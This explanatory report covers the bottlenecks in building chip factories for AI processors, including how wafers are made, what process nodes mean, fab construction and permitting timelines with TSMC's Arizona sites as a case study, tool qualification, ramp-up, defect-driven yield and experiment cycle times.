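# Bottlenecks in building chip factories for AI: machines, packaging, construction time and proposals for redesign

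## What does a fab for AI chips do?

A fab, or fabrication plant, is a factory that makes computer chips on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon, 300 mm across in modern fabs. Each wafer carries many copies of the same chip, which a saw cuts apart into individual dies. The chips that train and run AI systems come from a small number of very expensive fabs, mainly those of the Taiwanese company TSMC, and in 2026 orders exceed what these fabs can make. According to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026), demand for AI processors kept two generations of TSMC's production lines fully booked in the second quarter. How fast supply can grow depends on how quickly companies can build more fabs, fill them with machines and bring them to full output, and on whether memory and packaging grow at the same pace.

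An AI chip, as sold, is a package of several dies. One or more logic dies do the calculating. Stacks of memory dies, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), sit beside them. The memory dies come from different fabs than the logic dies, and usually from different companies.

### From blank wafer to finished package

The logic die starts as a slice of very pure silicon, polished until it is extremely smooth. The fab then repeatedly adds a film and cuts a pattern into it. Li (2023) describes the steps in order in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, an introduction from the Dutch machine maker ASML. First, a deposition machine lays down a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material. (The industry calls such machines tools.) A second tool then coats the film with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light.

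The next step is lithography, which prints the pattern on the wafer. The tool shines light through a mask, or reflects light off one. A mask is a plate that holds the pattern for a single layer. The optics shrink that pattern on its way to the wafer, as ASML's *Lithography principles* explains. Light blurs and bends at this scale, so engineers distort the pattern on the mask to make the printed result come out right.

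The tool prints one field, shifts the wafer and prints the next, dozens of times, until it has covered the disc. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview of March 2026, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip supply chain research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the size of a field as 26 by 33 mm. A die can be no larger than the field, which has an area of 858 square millimetres. A 300 mm wafer could fit at most about 80 dies of that size, and the round edge wastes some of the space. A wafer can hold thousands of small chips but only dozens of AI processors, which are among the largest dies anyone makes.

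A developing liquid dissolves the most common type of resist wherever light has struck it, leaving openings. An etching tool then removes the film beneath the openings with reactive gas or a chemical bath. On some layers, another tool fires ions into the bare silicon to change how it conducts electricity, which forms the transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. The fab then strips off the leftover resist, cleans the wafer, inspects and measures it, and starts on the next film.

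One round of this cycle, with its own mask, makes one patterned layer. Patel counts about 70 such layers on a 3 nm-generation wafer. About 20 need extreme-ultraviolet lithography (EUV), which uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm and prints the finest lines. The others use the older deep-ultraviolet method (DUV), with wavelengths of 193 nm or more. Using both methods saves money because, as ASML's *How microchips are made* notes, the less critical layers have larger features that the older machines print well enough. An EUV pass is one exposure of a whole wafer in an EUV machine. Patel puts lithography at 30% of the cost of an advanced logic chip.

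If each of the 70 layers spoiled just 1% of the dies, about half the dies on the finished wafer would be scrap, because 0.99 multiplied by itself 70 times is about 0.49. At 0.1% per layer, the loss would be about 7%. The share of dies that work is called the yield, and much of a fab's design and routine exists to protect it. Each layer has to line up with those below to within about 3 nm. The air has to be almost free of dust, so the wafers travel through a cleanroom, where the fab also controls temperature and vibration. ASML describes the usual standard as at most ten particles of 100 to 200 nm in a cubic metre of air, and none larger. A modern hospital has about 10,000 dust particles in the same volume.

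After the last layer, testers touch fine probes to every die and record which ones work. A diamond saw then cuts the wafer apart. An ordinary chip goes onto a substrate, a small baseboard that carries signals in and out, and gets a metal lid to spread the heat. An AI chip needs one more stage, advanced packaging, in which a machine sets the logic dies and the HBM stacks side by side on a shared, densely wired base. Even a logic die with no defects can't be used without this memory. TSMC's version of advanced packaging, CoWoS, is used for most AI chips. A last round of tests follows.

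### What a node is, and why AI chips need an advanced one

Logic processes come in generations, or nodes, with names such as 7 nm, 5 nm, 3 nm and 2 nm. According to *The Node Is Nonsense* (Moore, 2020), the number once measured two dimensions that were about equal for decades: the length of a transistor's gate (the part that switches the current) and half the distance from one wire to the next. Each generation shrank both by about 30%, so about twice as many transistors fitted into the same area (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5).

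In the mid-1990s the two dimensions began to differ because chipmakers shrank the gate faster than the wiring. Later they also changed the shape of the transistor. At Intel's 22 nm node of 2011, the gates were 26 nm long, half the wire spacing was 40 nm, and the upright fins that carried the current were 8 nm wide, so the node's name matched none of these dimensions.

For a better guide to density, engineers multiply the smallest distance between gates by the smallest distance between wires, which gives roughly the least area a transistor can occupy. For 5 nm chips, Moore reports distances of 48 nm and 36 nm, which give an area of 1,728 square nanometres. A 2021 industry roadmap projected 45 nm and 20 nm for the 2 nm node, which give 900 square nanometres. The area therefore falls by about half over two generations, whereas it would fall by a factor of about six if the node names were actual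 lengths.

A halving still matters a great deal for AI, because large models do not fit on one chip. In Patel's example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek spread one model over 160 processors to serve its users. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second or more inside a chip, about one terabyte a second between neighbouring chips, and about a tenth of that between racks of servers. Moving data between chips takes time and electricity, and a denser node reduces the need for it by fitting more of the work on each chip. Smaller transistors also use less power for the same calculation, which is important when a data centre has a fixed power supply.

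The benefit of a newer node alone is harder to estimate. Patel cites a gap of about twenty times between Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell processor generations when both run the same models at the same speed for the user. But both generations use the same node, so the gap comes from better chip design and networking and can't be used to estimate what a newer node adds.

AI chips are not the first products made on the newest node. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) lists the first 2 nm products as Intel's Panther Lake laptop processor and Samsung's Exynos 2600 phone processor, both on sale in the first quarter of 2026. TSMC earned its first 2 nm revenue in the following quarter. Nvidia's new AI processor for 2026, Rubin, is mainly a 3 nm product with some 5 nm parts.

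### Who makes what

Nvidia designs chips but owns no fab. It has its chips made by a foundry, a company that manufactures other firms' designs. TSMC took 72.5% of the world's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and Samsung came second with 5.9%, according to TrendForce. These shares are only a rough guide to the leading edge, because they include older nodes and exclude the processors Intel makes for itself. Moore wrote in 2020 that only TSMC, Samsung and Intel were still pursuing the most advanced logic nodes.

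Three companies supply HBM. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research figures cited in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026). Samsung's share was 21% one quarter earlier, so the ranking is less settled than it is in logic chips.

Chipmakers buy their tools from equipment companies, a market that TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* values at $136.2 billion for 2025. ASML, the only seller of EUV machines, took $27.5 billion of it, about a fifth. The next four suppliers are Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA. According to Castellano's *ASML solidifies position as #1 semiconductor equipment company in 2025*, their sales depend on etching, deposition, inspection and cleaning. Yole Group's *Status of the Wafer Fab Equipment Industry 2026*, which defines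 the market somewhat more narrowly, puts it at $129 billion in 2025, rising to about $162 billion in 2026.

| Company | Country | Part in making AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Taiwan | Logic dies for Nvidia and others; advanced packaging |
| Samsung | South Korea | Logic dies; HBM |
| Intel | United States | Logic dies, mostly for its own processors |
| SK Hynix | South Korea | HBM |
| Micron | United States | HBM |
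| ASML | Netherlands | Lithography tools; the only seller of EUV |
| Applied Materials | United States | Deposition, etching and ion-implantation tools |
| Lam Research | United States | Etching and deposition tools |
| Tokyo Electron | Japan | Tools for resist coating, etching, deposition and cleaning |
| KLA | United States | Inspection and measurement tools |

### How to count capacity

The usual measure of a fab's size is wafer starts per month, the number of blank wafers that enter the line. The number of good dies that come out also depends on the yield and the size of the die.

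AI companies plan data centres by how much electricity they will draw, so they measure chips in gigawatts rather than wafers. A gigawatt of AI chips is enough to fill a one-gigawatt data centre. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of DRAM, the kind of memory used in HBM stacks. A fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month at 3 nm processes 240,000 a year, enough for a little over four gigawatts of Rubin chips if it makes nothing else. Memory makers would have to start about 62,000 DRAM wafers a month to supply those chips.

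The conversion is approximate because the wafer counts are an outside analyst's estimate and apply to only one product. A gigawatt also measures power rather than computing, so a gigawatt of Rubin chips can do far more computing than a gigawatt of the chips Nvidia sold three years earlier.

### Binding constraints and lead times

In a hypothetical four-step chain, a logic fab can supply dies for 100 chips a week, a memory fab can supply stacks for 80, a packaging plant can join the parts for 50, and a test floor can check 120. The chain delivers 50 chips a week. If the logic fab doubles in size, the chain still delivers 50, and unused dies pile up at the packaging plant. Adding memory or testing capacity doesn't raise output either. Only more packaging does, so packaging is the binding constraint, which means the only step whose expansion would raise total output.

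If the packaging plant then doubles its capacity to 100, output rises only to 80, because memory has become the slowest step. Half the money spent on the packaging expansion could have achieved nearly the same output.

Lead time is the wait between ordering something and being able to use it. Suppose extra packaging capacity takes one year to arrive and extra memory capacity takes three. A planner who orders packaging today, and memory only when it runs short, gets past 80 chips a week in year four, while one who orders both today gets there in year three. But the second planner has to pay for memory capacity while memory is plentiful, which few companies like to do.

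In a real fab, a wafer returns to the same type of tool many times. Each type of tool can therefore support an output equal to its total capacity divided by the number of visits each wafer makes, and the lowest of these figures sets the output of the line. With 20 EUV passes per wafer, a group of machines that can expose 100 wafers an hour supports only five finished wafers an hour. If the next node needs 25 passes, the same machines support four.

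### The stages of a fab project

Adding large amounts of logic or memory capacity requires building a new fab or a new section of an existing one. The stages, in order, are site and permits, construction, tool installation, qualification, and production ramp-up.

The company first secures land with enough power and water and obtains approvals. Builders then put up the structure, the cleanroom inside it, and the systems that supply it with electricity, purified water and gases. Next, crews install the chipmaking machines, the largest of which have to be assembled on site. ASML assembles and tests each EUV machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, and flies it to the customer in several aircraft. Crews then reassemble and retest it at the customer's site.

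In qualification, engineers run trial wafers to show that each tool, and then the whole process, works within its limits, and customers check the resulting chips. During the ramp, the last stage, the fab raises its wafer starts and yield to the planned levels. The stages overlap, since crews can install tools in one part of a cleanroom while builders finish another. A fab whose owner says it has "opened" may therefore still be installing most of its machines and starting only a fraction of its planned wafers.

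## How long does it take to build a fab, and where do the months go?

Published figures for how long it takes to build a fab range from 19 months to five years, mainly because their start and end points differ.

### What each figure counts

*No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), has the largest sample, about 635 fabs built around the world between 1990 and 2020. They took an average of 682 days, or about 22 months, from the start of construction to the start of production. The dates come from World Fab Forecast, a database of the industry association SEMI. Japan averaged 584 days, South Korea 620, Taiwan 654, China 701 and the Americas 736. The average for the United States alone rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, while Taiwan's rose from 610 to 642.

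These averages are only a loose guide to fabs for AI chips. They cover three decades and every kind of fab, and SEMI's forecasts include lines for wafers as small as 50 mm. VerWey left out expansions of existing fabs, which are common at TSMC and Samsung. VerWey also did not count leading-edge fabs separately, and instead used fabs with at least 100,000 wafer starts a month as a proxy. China built 32 of these, the rest of the world 24 and the United States none.

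Size is a poor way to identify fabs that make advanced logic chips. A large memory fab passes the test, while TSMC's Arizona site, which TSMC expects to produce tens of thousands of wafers a month, would fail it despite making 4 nm chips. Taiwan's four fabs above the size threshold took 731 days on average, longer than fabs of that size in any other region, so Taiwan's overall average may understate how long its largest projects take. The US average for the 2010s comes from 22 fabs, so one project that ran two years late would have added 33 days to it.

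Exyte, an engineering company that has worked on close to 300 fabs, starts its count earlier, with permits and design. Semiconductor Digest reported Exyte's figures from a talk by Herbert Blaschitz, an executive there, and Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* broke them down by stage. A US fab takes 38 months, with construction starting in month 14 and lasting 24. A Taiwanese fab takes 19 months, with construction starting in month 6 and lasting 13. Of the 19 extra months in the US, 8 come before construction and 11 during it. It is unclear how many projects these averages cover. Blaschitz's example from Taiwan was a single very large fab, which took about 20 months.

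Exyte's construction times are shorter than VerWey's for the 2010s, by about six months in the United States and eight in Taiwan. The most likely reason is that Exyte, as a builder, stops counting when the facility is ready, whereas VerWey also counts the months spent installing the tools and getting them running. However, Semiconductor Digest describes Exyte's end point as the moment when a fab can start making wafers. The United States trails Taiwan by similar margins in both sources, 9 months in VerWey's and 11 in Exyte's. The sources differ more on Southeast Asia, which is the slowest region in VerWey's sample, at 781 days, but the second-fastest in Exyte's, at 23 months including permits and design, although Exyte counts only Singapore and Malaysia.

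The third common figure is three to five years. Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works* gives this as the time to complete a fab, and C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman, reached the same range in 2026 by adding the production ramp to construction time. Answering analysts' questions about Terafab, Elon Musk's chip factory project, Wei said a new fab takes two to three years to build, with "no shortcuts", and another one to two years to ramp up production, SemiWiki reported.

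In Taiwan, going from the first permit application to full output takes roughly 39 to 51 months, the sum of 6 months before construction, 21 months from construction to first production, and one to two years of ramp-up. The same calculation gives 56 to 68 months for the United States.

| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Taiwan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exyte, construction only | Construction | Facility ready | 13 months | 24 months |
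| Exyte, total | Permits and design | Facility ready | 19 months | 38 months |
| VerWey, 2010s | Construction | First production | 21 months | 30 months |
| Wei | Construction | End of ramp | 3 to 5 years, no country given | 3 to 5 years, no country given |

### What goes into the building

According to Blaschitz, a leading-edge fab costs more than $20 billion, including $4 billion to $6 billion for the building and its systems. Construction takes 30 to 40 million hours of work. Intel lists 600,000 cubic metres of concrete, 75,000 tons of reinforcing steel and 9,000 km of cable for one fab. Blaschitz gives the same quantities in US units, so both sources probably describe one very large project. ENR's *Intel's $20B Arizona Chip Plant Project Poised to Make National Impact* reports that Intel's Fab 42 in Arizona, which began operations in 2020, needed less than a sixth as much concrete.

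For a fab of the size Intel describes, crews first remove more than a million cubic metres of soil and rock. They then lay foundations that keep vibration away from the tools, because lithography tools can't align a chip's layers if the floor vibrates. *Structural Engineering's Importance in Semiconductor Fab Design* (Cheshire and Brown, 2024) lists people walking in the cleanroom, machinery, and nearby roads and railways among the sources of vibration. Engineers stiffen the frame, put the heavy utility plant in a separate structure, mount pipes on springs and set the tools on special bases. The cleanroom floor can also be structurally separate from the rest of the building. Semiconductor Digest's *Constructing Vibration-Free Cleanrooms* describes one method, in which crews set upright steel beams in four feet (1.2 m) of concrete and join them at the top.

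Intel's fabs have four levels. The lowest holds electrical panels, chillers, compressors and the mains, which are the large pipes and ducts that serve the whole building. One chiller can weigh 50 tonnes. The second level, the clean sub-fab, holds thousands of pumps, transformers and power cabinets. Smaller pipes, called laterals, run through it and carry gases, liquids and waste to and from the tools. The cleanroom is on the third level, and the fan deck above it holds the air-handling systems.

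For the cleanest rooms, builders have to find substitutes for ordinary seals and construction adhesives, which give off vapours that can spoil wafers.

A modern fab uses around five million gallons (19 million litres) of water a day, according to VerWey. Much of it rinses wafers, and a treatment plant must first remove minerals and particles from that water to make it ultrapure. Suppliers of gases and chemicals often need land close to the fab, so several Taiwanese suppliers decided to follow TSMC to Arizona. One supplier of specialty gases estimated that a plant in the United States would cost it five to six times as much as one in Taiwan.

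A leading-edge fab can use as much electricity in a year as 50,000 homes, and it needs an uninterrupted supply. When the Texas grid failed in February 2021, several chip factories shut down for weeks, which cost Samsung alone more than $270 million.

Exyte's typical large fab has 2,000 tools in a cleanroom of 40,000 square metres, more than five football pitches. Each tool has about 50 connections for power, water, gases and exhaust, so fitters have to make about 100,000 in total.

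Some of this work has to happen in sequence. Crews can't raise the frame before the foundations have set, or fit out a cleanroom before the roof and walls keep out rain and dust. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC brings its most advanced chipmaking node to the US yet* describes the last steps. Once the building and its main systems are complete, the chipmaker installs lifts and air handling, then checks that temperature, pressure and humidity stay stable before moving in the production tools.

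One late item can delay every step that depends on it. If the chillers arrive late, the cleanroom can't hold its temperature, so it can't pass its test and tool installation has to wait. McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs*, an article on US projects, reports that suppliers have too often delivered mechanical, electrical and plumbing systems late, even when owners ordered them well in advance.

Other work can go on in parallel. Crews can build the utility plant at the same time as the fab, and factories elsewhere can make pipe sections and electrical cabinets while the concrete is poured. A few systems can wait until after production starts. For example, TSMC expects to complete its water-recycling plant in Arizona in 2028, about four years after the first fab there began volume production.

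But working in parallel forces the owner to fix the design early. Cheshire and Brown point out that newer fabs hang their wafer storage from the ceiling to save floor space, which puts more weight on the roof. The owner has to choose the transport system before the engineers can finish designing the frame.

### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020, began construction in 2021 and held a ceremony for the arrival of the first tools in December 2022. At the time, TSMC (2022) expected production to begin in 2024. A later schedule from NIST, the US government's standards institute, gave the first half of 2025. Commercial production started in the fourth quarter of 2024, according to Focus Taiwan. The project took about four and a half years: roughly a year before construction, less than two years from the start of construction to the first tools, and about two years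 from the first tools to volume production.

Critics have overstated the delay at the Arizona fab, which began production less than four years after builders broke ground. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Arizona* puts that time at nearly five years, against a typical two in Taiwan, but five years is closer to the time from announcement to production. The fab still took longer than is typical in Taiwan and longer than VerWey's US average for the 2010s.

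TechPowerUp blames labour problems, rising costs and cultural differences. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, listed nearly the same problems at WaferTech, the company's earlier US fab, in a speech quoted in SemiAnalysis' *TSMC overseas fabs a success*, but he added that TSMC was far better prepared this time. A TSMC executive emphasised builders, telling the newspaper Nikkei of "a painful learning curve" and saying that TSMC now knew which local contractors it could work with, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US*.

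Blaschitz also considers experience the main difference between Taiwan and the West. Taiwanese builders work from drawings with half the usual detail because they do the same job every day. Few US builders had worked on large fabs, and fewer still had worked for TSMC. McKinsey exaggerates when it states that the United States had seen no large-scale fab construction for more than 20 years, since more than 4,000 workers built Intel's Fab 42 near TSMC's site.

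The later Arizona fabs show how much of a schedule can depend on the owner's plans.

| Arizona fab | Construction began | First tools | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (4 nm) | 2021 | December 2022 | Late 2024 |
| Second (3 nm) | By December 2022 | Second half of 2026 | Planned for third quarter of 2027 |
| Third (2 nm and newer) | April 2025 | Planned for September 2027 | Planned by end of decade |
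| Fourth | Site preparation by July 2026 | No date | No date |
| Fifth | December 2026 | No date | No date |

In 2022 TSMC promised that its second Arizona fab would be in production in 2026. The date then slipped to 2028. In January 2026 Wei moved it up to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner, and by October the target was the third quarter of 2027, according to 张 in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report on TSMC's results call. Builders had finished the structure in April 2025, the Arizona Technology Council reported. In July 2026 TSMC had still not moved the tools in, and Chen (2026) expected them in the fourth quarter, in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*. TSMC was installing them by the time of Wei's October call.

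For about a year and a half, the second fab's structure was finished but had no production tools. Part of that time went into air handling and other fitting-out, but constructing the building did not determine the date of first output. If TSMC meets its target, the second fab will reach volume production more than four and a half years after construction began, over a year longer than the first fab took. But it will have gone from first tools to volume production in about a year, half the time the first fab needed.

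So far, the third fab is not clearly being built faster than the earlier ones. According to Chen, its first tools are due in September 2027, 29 months after groundbreaking. New Electronics' *TSMC looks to compress Arizona fab construction into just two years* reported a two-year goal, which no Arizona fab since the first has met. TSMC has announced no production date for the fifth fab, where work began on 4 December 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

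TSMC's plans in Taiwan are faster. At its new site in Taichung, crews had largely finished driving the foundation piles by May 2026. Trial production of 1.4 nm chips could start there as early as the third quarter of 2027 and mass production in the second half of 2028, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Upgrades Central Taiwan 28/22nm Fab to 4nm* (2026). That schedule allows about 16 months between pile driving and trial production, for a node that no one yet makes in volume.

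### Ordinary ways to save time

Permits get the most attention in the United States. In 2017, a White House advisory council found that they could take 12 to 18 months for large fabs and that the Clean Air Act was the main obstacle, according to CSIS's *What Environmental Regulations Mean for Fab Construction*. VerWey and CSIS also warned that federal subsidies could trigger a federal environmental review, which in its fullest form took 4.5 years on average. Congress has since exempted certain fabs from these reviews.

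Exyte's figures imply that building a fab in the United States would take eight months less if permits and design went as quickly as in Taiwan. Permit reform alone would save less time, since part of the difference is design. The best-documented success is at a fab that was already running, Intel's plant in Aloha, Oregon. A flexible air permit let Intel make 150 to 200 equipment and process changes there without separate approvals, which saved "hundreds of business days".

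Permits can also delay construction. TSMC began work on its third Arizona fab within hours of receiving the permit, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Starts Building US Chip Factory Within Hours Of Receiving Permit*, so the crews must have been ready. But a company with a large site can apply for the next fab's permit while it builds the current one, as TSMC did for its fourth. Faster permits therefore help most with the first fab on a new site.

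Tom's Hardware attributes much of Taiwan's speed to round-the-clock construction. Construction takes 11 months longer in the United States than in Taiwan, and working around the clock could save only part of that, because Taiwan also has experienced crews and better supply chains. It would also require more people. Putting 35 million hours of work into a building takes about 8,400 people working 40 hours a week for 24 months, or about 15,500 for 13 months. The United States is already short of such workers. McKinsey's *Strategies for building US semiconductor fabs* estimates that the country needs 200,000 to 300,000 more electricians, welders, pipe fitters and other skilled workers to complete $400 billion of planned projects in semiconductors and other advanced industries.

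Prefabrication moves some of the work off site, to places where labour may be cheaper and easier to find. Builders can order sections of cleanroom, utility equipment already mounted on frames, or precast concrete. McKinsey expects this to shorten schedules but doesn't say by how many months, and it warns that owners then have to manage several small building sites and more complicated deliveries. The only measured saving it reports is eight weeks on one fab, where project managers used a shared digital system to track progress and risks. Blaschitz recommends testing a digital model of the fab before construction but doesn't estimate the time saved.

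A company can also put up the building before it is sure of demand and add tools later. TSMC's second Arizona fab shows the benefit, whether or not TSMC planned it that way. The building was already there when customers asked for more chips. If TSMC had broken ground in January 2026, when it brought the date forward, 24 months of construction would have delayed the first tools until early 2028, more than a year after they actually arrived. Building the shell early can save at most the full construction time, which Exyte puts at 13 months in Taiwan and 24 in the United States.

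Building the shell early ties up capital while it stands empty. VerWey puts the shell at 20 to 40% of the cost of a new fab. At an interest rate of 8%, a $5 billion building that stands empty for two years costs about $800 million in financing, and more if demand never comes. But the tools cost several times as much as the building, so a company that builds early and buys tools late risks only the smaller part of its money. Singapore's government bears some of this risk by offering chipmakers plots with roads and power already in place, and even ready-made buildings with chilled water, gas supply and vibration control.

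Repeating one design should save time on drawings, orders and training, but the evidence is mixed. Intel started two fabs together on its Arizona campus in 2021, with a contractor that had built there before. It still expected the first to take three years, opening in 2024, and the second to open a year later.

TSMC's plans in Taiwan are more encouraging. In October 2026 it announced another 3 nm fab in Tainan, where it already makes 3 nm chips, with volume production planned for the first half of 2028. That is 15 to 20 months after the announcement, shorter than VerWey's average for Taiwan, even though his average runs only to first production, which comes earlier. But TSMC may have begun work before the announcement, so building another fab of the same kind may not explain the short schedule.

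The quickest option is to convert an existing fab. LaPedus's *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* quotes Krish Sankar, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, who wrote in July 2026 that TSMC was converting some of its 28 nm capacity to 3 nm at Fab 15 in Taichung. Sankar may have merged two projects that reports from Taiwan describe separately. TrendForce reports that TSMC is refitting the older half, Fab 15A, from 28 and 22 nm to 4 nm, at a cost of more than NT$100 billion (about US$3 billion). Global Semi Research reports that TSMC is adding 3 nm tools to Fab 15B, which makes 7 nm chips. Focus Taiwan reported in April that TSMC had confirmed it was also converting 5 nm capacity to 3 nm.

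TSMC aims to add 25,000 wafers a month within a year by converting Fab 15B, keeping its cleanroom and staff. A new fab in Taiwan would take about 27 months from permits to first production, so the conversion would save at least 15 months if it goes to plan. Patel estimates the extra wafers would be enough for about five gigawatts of Rubin chips a year.

But conversion takes capacity away from other products. TSMC's output of 28 nm wafers fell from about 200,000 a month early in 2026 to 150,000 in June, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Cuts 28nm Output by Over 25% Since Early 2026* (2026), and some customers have turned to other foundries. AI chips also need some of the old lines, because TSMC is using more of its remaining 28 nm capacity to make interposers, the silicon bases that connect logic dies to memory in advanced packaging.

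A converted fab also needs new tools. TSMC is moving some of the 28 nm equipment from Fab 15A to its new fab in Dresden, Germany, and has to buy replacements, including EUV machines, that can make 4 nm chips. Engineers then have to install and qualify these tools and raise the yield, as they would in a new building.

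## Why does a finished fab take so long to reach full output?

When the cleanroom opens, it is still almost empty. Crews have to install as many as 2,000 tools, and engineers have to test each one. On a new process, the first complete wafers may carry few working chips. C.C. Wei estimates that the ramp, which involves raising both the number of wafers and the yield (the share of chips that work), takes one to two years. Chip output is the product of the two, so a fab that starts half its planned wafers and reaches half its planned yield delivers a quarter of its planned chips.

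### Installing and qualifying the tools

Crews first set each tool on its base and level it. Fitters make about 50 connections between the tool and the building's systems, then check the gas lines for leaks. The supplier's engineers switch the tool on and adjust it until it meets its specification.

The chipmaker's engineers then run test wafers through the tool. They count the particles it adds, measure the films it deposits or the depth it etches, and check that the results are the same across each wafer and between wafers. They release the tool for production when its results match those of the same kind of tool in a working fab.

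Filling a 2,000-tool fab in one year means installing and qualifying five or six tools every day. Moor Insights & Strategy's *Intel's Leading-Edge Buildout Showcases What It Takes to Create a Modern Chip* describes this as painstaking work that needs its own specialised engineers. (Intel is a client of the firm.) Late deliveries add to the delay. TechSpot's *TSMC's CEO jokes that chip shortage is the fault of ASML* (2026) reports that the CEO, C.C. Wei, told customers at a ceremony in Arizona on 4 December 2026 that TSMC was short of wafers because its suppliers had not delivered enough tools.

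A fab can start its first wafers long before all its tools are installed. One working tool of each type is enough to take a wafer through the whole process, and crews can add more while engineers run trials. Monthly wafer starts then rise in steps as more tools become ready. If a fab needs ten etching tools of a certain type to process 20,000 wafers a month and only six are ready, it can start only 12,000, however many tools of other types it has. While a partly equipped fab has only one tool of a given type, a breakdown of that tool stops all production.

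TSMC's first Arizona fab received its first tools in December 2022. It began making engineering (trial) wafers in April 2024, according to remarks by Wei in Silicon UK's *TSMC Arizona Chip Plant Yields 4 Percent Higher Than Taiwan*. Installing and qualifying a complete line therefore took about 16 months, about twice as long as the six to eight months of trials before commercial production.

### Copying a process from another fab

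An advanced process has more than a thousand steps, each with its own settings, such as temperature, pressure and gas flow. Finding settings that work takes years, so chipmakers develop a process in one fab and copy it to others. Intel made this a formal policy, called Copy Exactly. A new fab uses the same tools, settings and materials as the fab where Intel developed the process, and no fab may change them on its own. If the new fab's yield is lower, engineers have fewer possible causes to check. But an improvement found at one fab has to wait until every fab can adopt it.

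Even carefully copying an existing fab takes work, because two tools of the same model never behave identically and the new site has its own water, gas supply and staff. Moor Insights & Strategy warns that nothing in a fab can simply be copied and pasted.

When TSMC opened its Arizona fab, it had been making 4 nm chips in volume in Taiwan for more than two years, so the new fab could copy settings that engineers had already optimised. But the gas supply was different. TSMC runs its own gas systems in Taiwan, while in Arizona it relies on a plant owned by the gas company Linde. An outage at that plant in 2025 sent impure gas into the fab, and TSMC had to scrap wafers worth millions of dollars. *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) cites figures from the journalist Tim Culpan that show the fab's profit falling from $140 million in the second quarter of 2025 to $1.4 million in the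 third. TSMC has not disclosed how much of that fall came from the scrapped wafers.

Distance from suppliers also slows repairs and troubleshooting. Cliff Hou, a TSMC executive, said in 2025 that the company's fabs in Taiwan can get anything they need within an hour. Most of TSMC's raw material suppliers had not set up in Arizona by late 2025.

TSMC took four years to bring operations to normal at WaferTech, the fab it founded in Washington State in 1996. Profit margins there stayed 20 to 25% below those on identical products made in Taiwan.

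### How defects limit the number of good dies

A particle or a flaw in a film can break a circuit and make the die useless. If such fatal defects fall on the wafer at random, the average number on a die is its area, A, multiplied by the number of fatal defects per unit of area, D. The share of dies with no fatal defect, which is the yield, is then

Y = exp(−A × D)

The largest AI processors measure about 8 square centimetres. At 0.5 fatal defects per square centimetre, a die of that size has four on average, and only about 2% of dies have none. This share, called the yield, rises to 45% at 0.1 defects per square centimetre and 67% at 0.05. A die of 1 square centimetre, closer to the size of a phone processor, has a yield of 61% even at 0.5.

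Chip designers reduce the loss by building in spare parts. Most of an AI processor is many copies of the same computing block, so the manufacturer can switch off a faulty block and still sell the chip. Nvidia's H100 processor, for example, has 144 such blocks, and the main data-centre version uses 132 of them. Spares don't help if the defect is in a part that exists only once.

In the last column of the table below, identical blocks fill 80% of a hypothetical die, and the manufacturer can sell the die with up to two defects in that area.

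| Fatal defects per cm² | Yield, 1 cm² die | Yield, 8 cm² die | Yield, 8 cm² die with spare blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 2% | 17% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% | 83% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 67% | 92% |

Spare blocks help most early in a ramp, when defects are common. They also reduce the benefit of later reductions in defects. Cutting the defect density from 0.1 to 0.05 produces 49% more good dies without spares, but only 11% more with them.

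Large dies usually yield somewhat better than the formula predicts because real defects tend to cluster, so several may land on one die and leave its neighbours intact. In a new process, many losses are also systematic rather than random. A pattern may fail in the same place on every wafer, or one tool may etch too deeply near the edge. Engineers can often eliminate such a fault once they find its cause, which is why yield can jump early in a ramp and then improve slowly.

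### Why each experiment takes months

To find out why dies fail, engineers change something in the process and see whether more dies work, but they get the final answer only when the wafers are finished. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) cites industry figures from 2021 showing that a wafer spends about 12 weeks in the fab on average, and 14 to 20 weeks at advanced nodes. If each experiment has to wait for the results of the one before, engineers at advanced nodes can run about three full-length experiments a year, or three to six during a ramp of one to two years.

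Wang warns that these figures are not measurements of fabs in 2026. According to the trade association ECIA, cycle time is most commonly measured in days per mask layer. Dylan Patel counts about 70 layers for a 3 nm wafer, so a cycle time of 14 to 20 weeks is about 1.4 to 2 days per layer.

Cycle times have probably grown since 2021. SEMI's *From Latency to Reaction* (2025) estimates they have risen by 14.8% a year since 2020, which would double them in five years. SEMI blames more complex processes, more densely packed equipment and tighter quality control. But it gives only an industry-wide growth rate, which is weak evidence about any single leading-edge fab. A fab can shorten its cycle times during a ramp, as Intel says it did in the second quarter of 2026.

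Engineers can learn faster in several ways. They can process and measure only the few layers under study, which takes days or weeks but misses problems that appear only when later layers go on top. They can try different settings on different wafers in the same batch. They can also give a batch priority at every tool, which can cut a month or more from its cycle time but makes all the other wafers wait longer.

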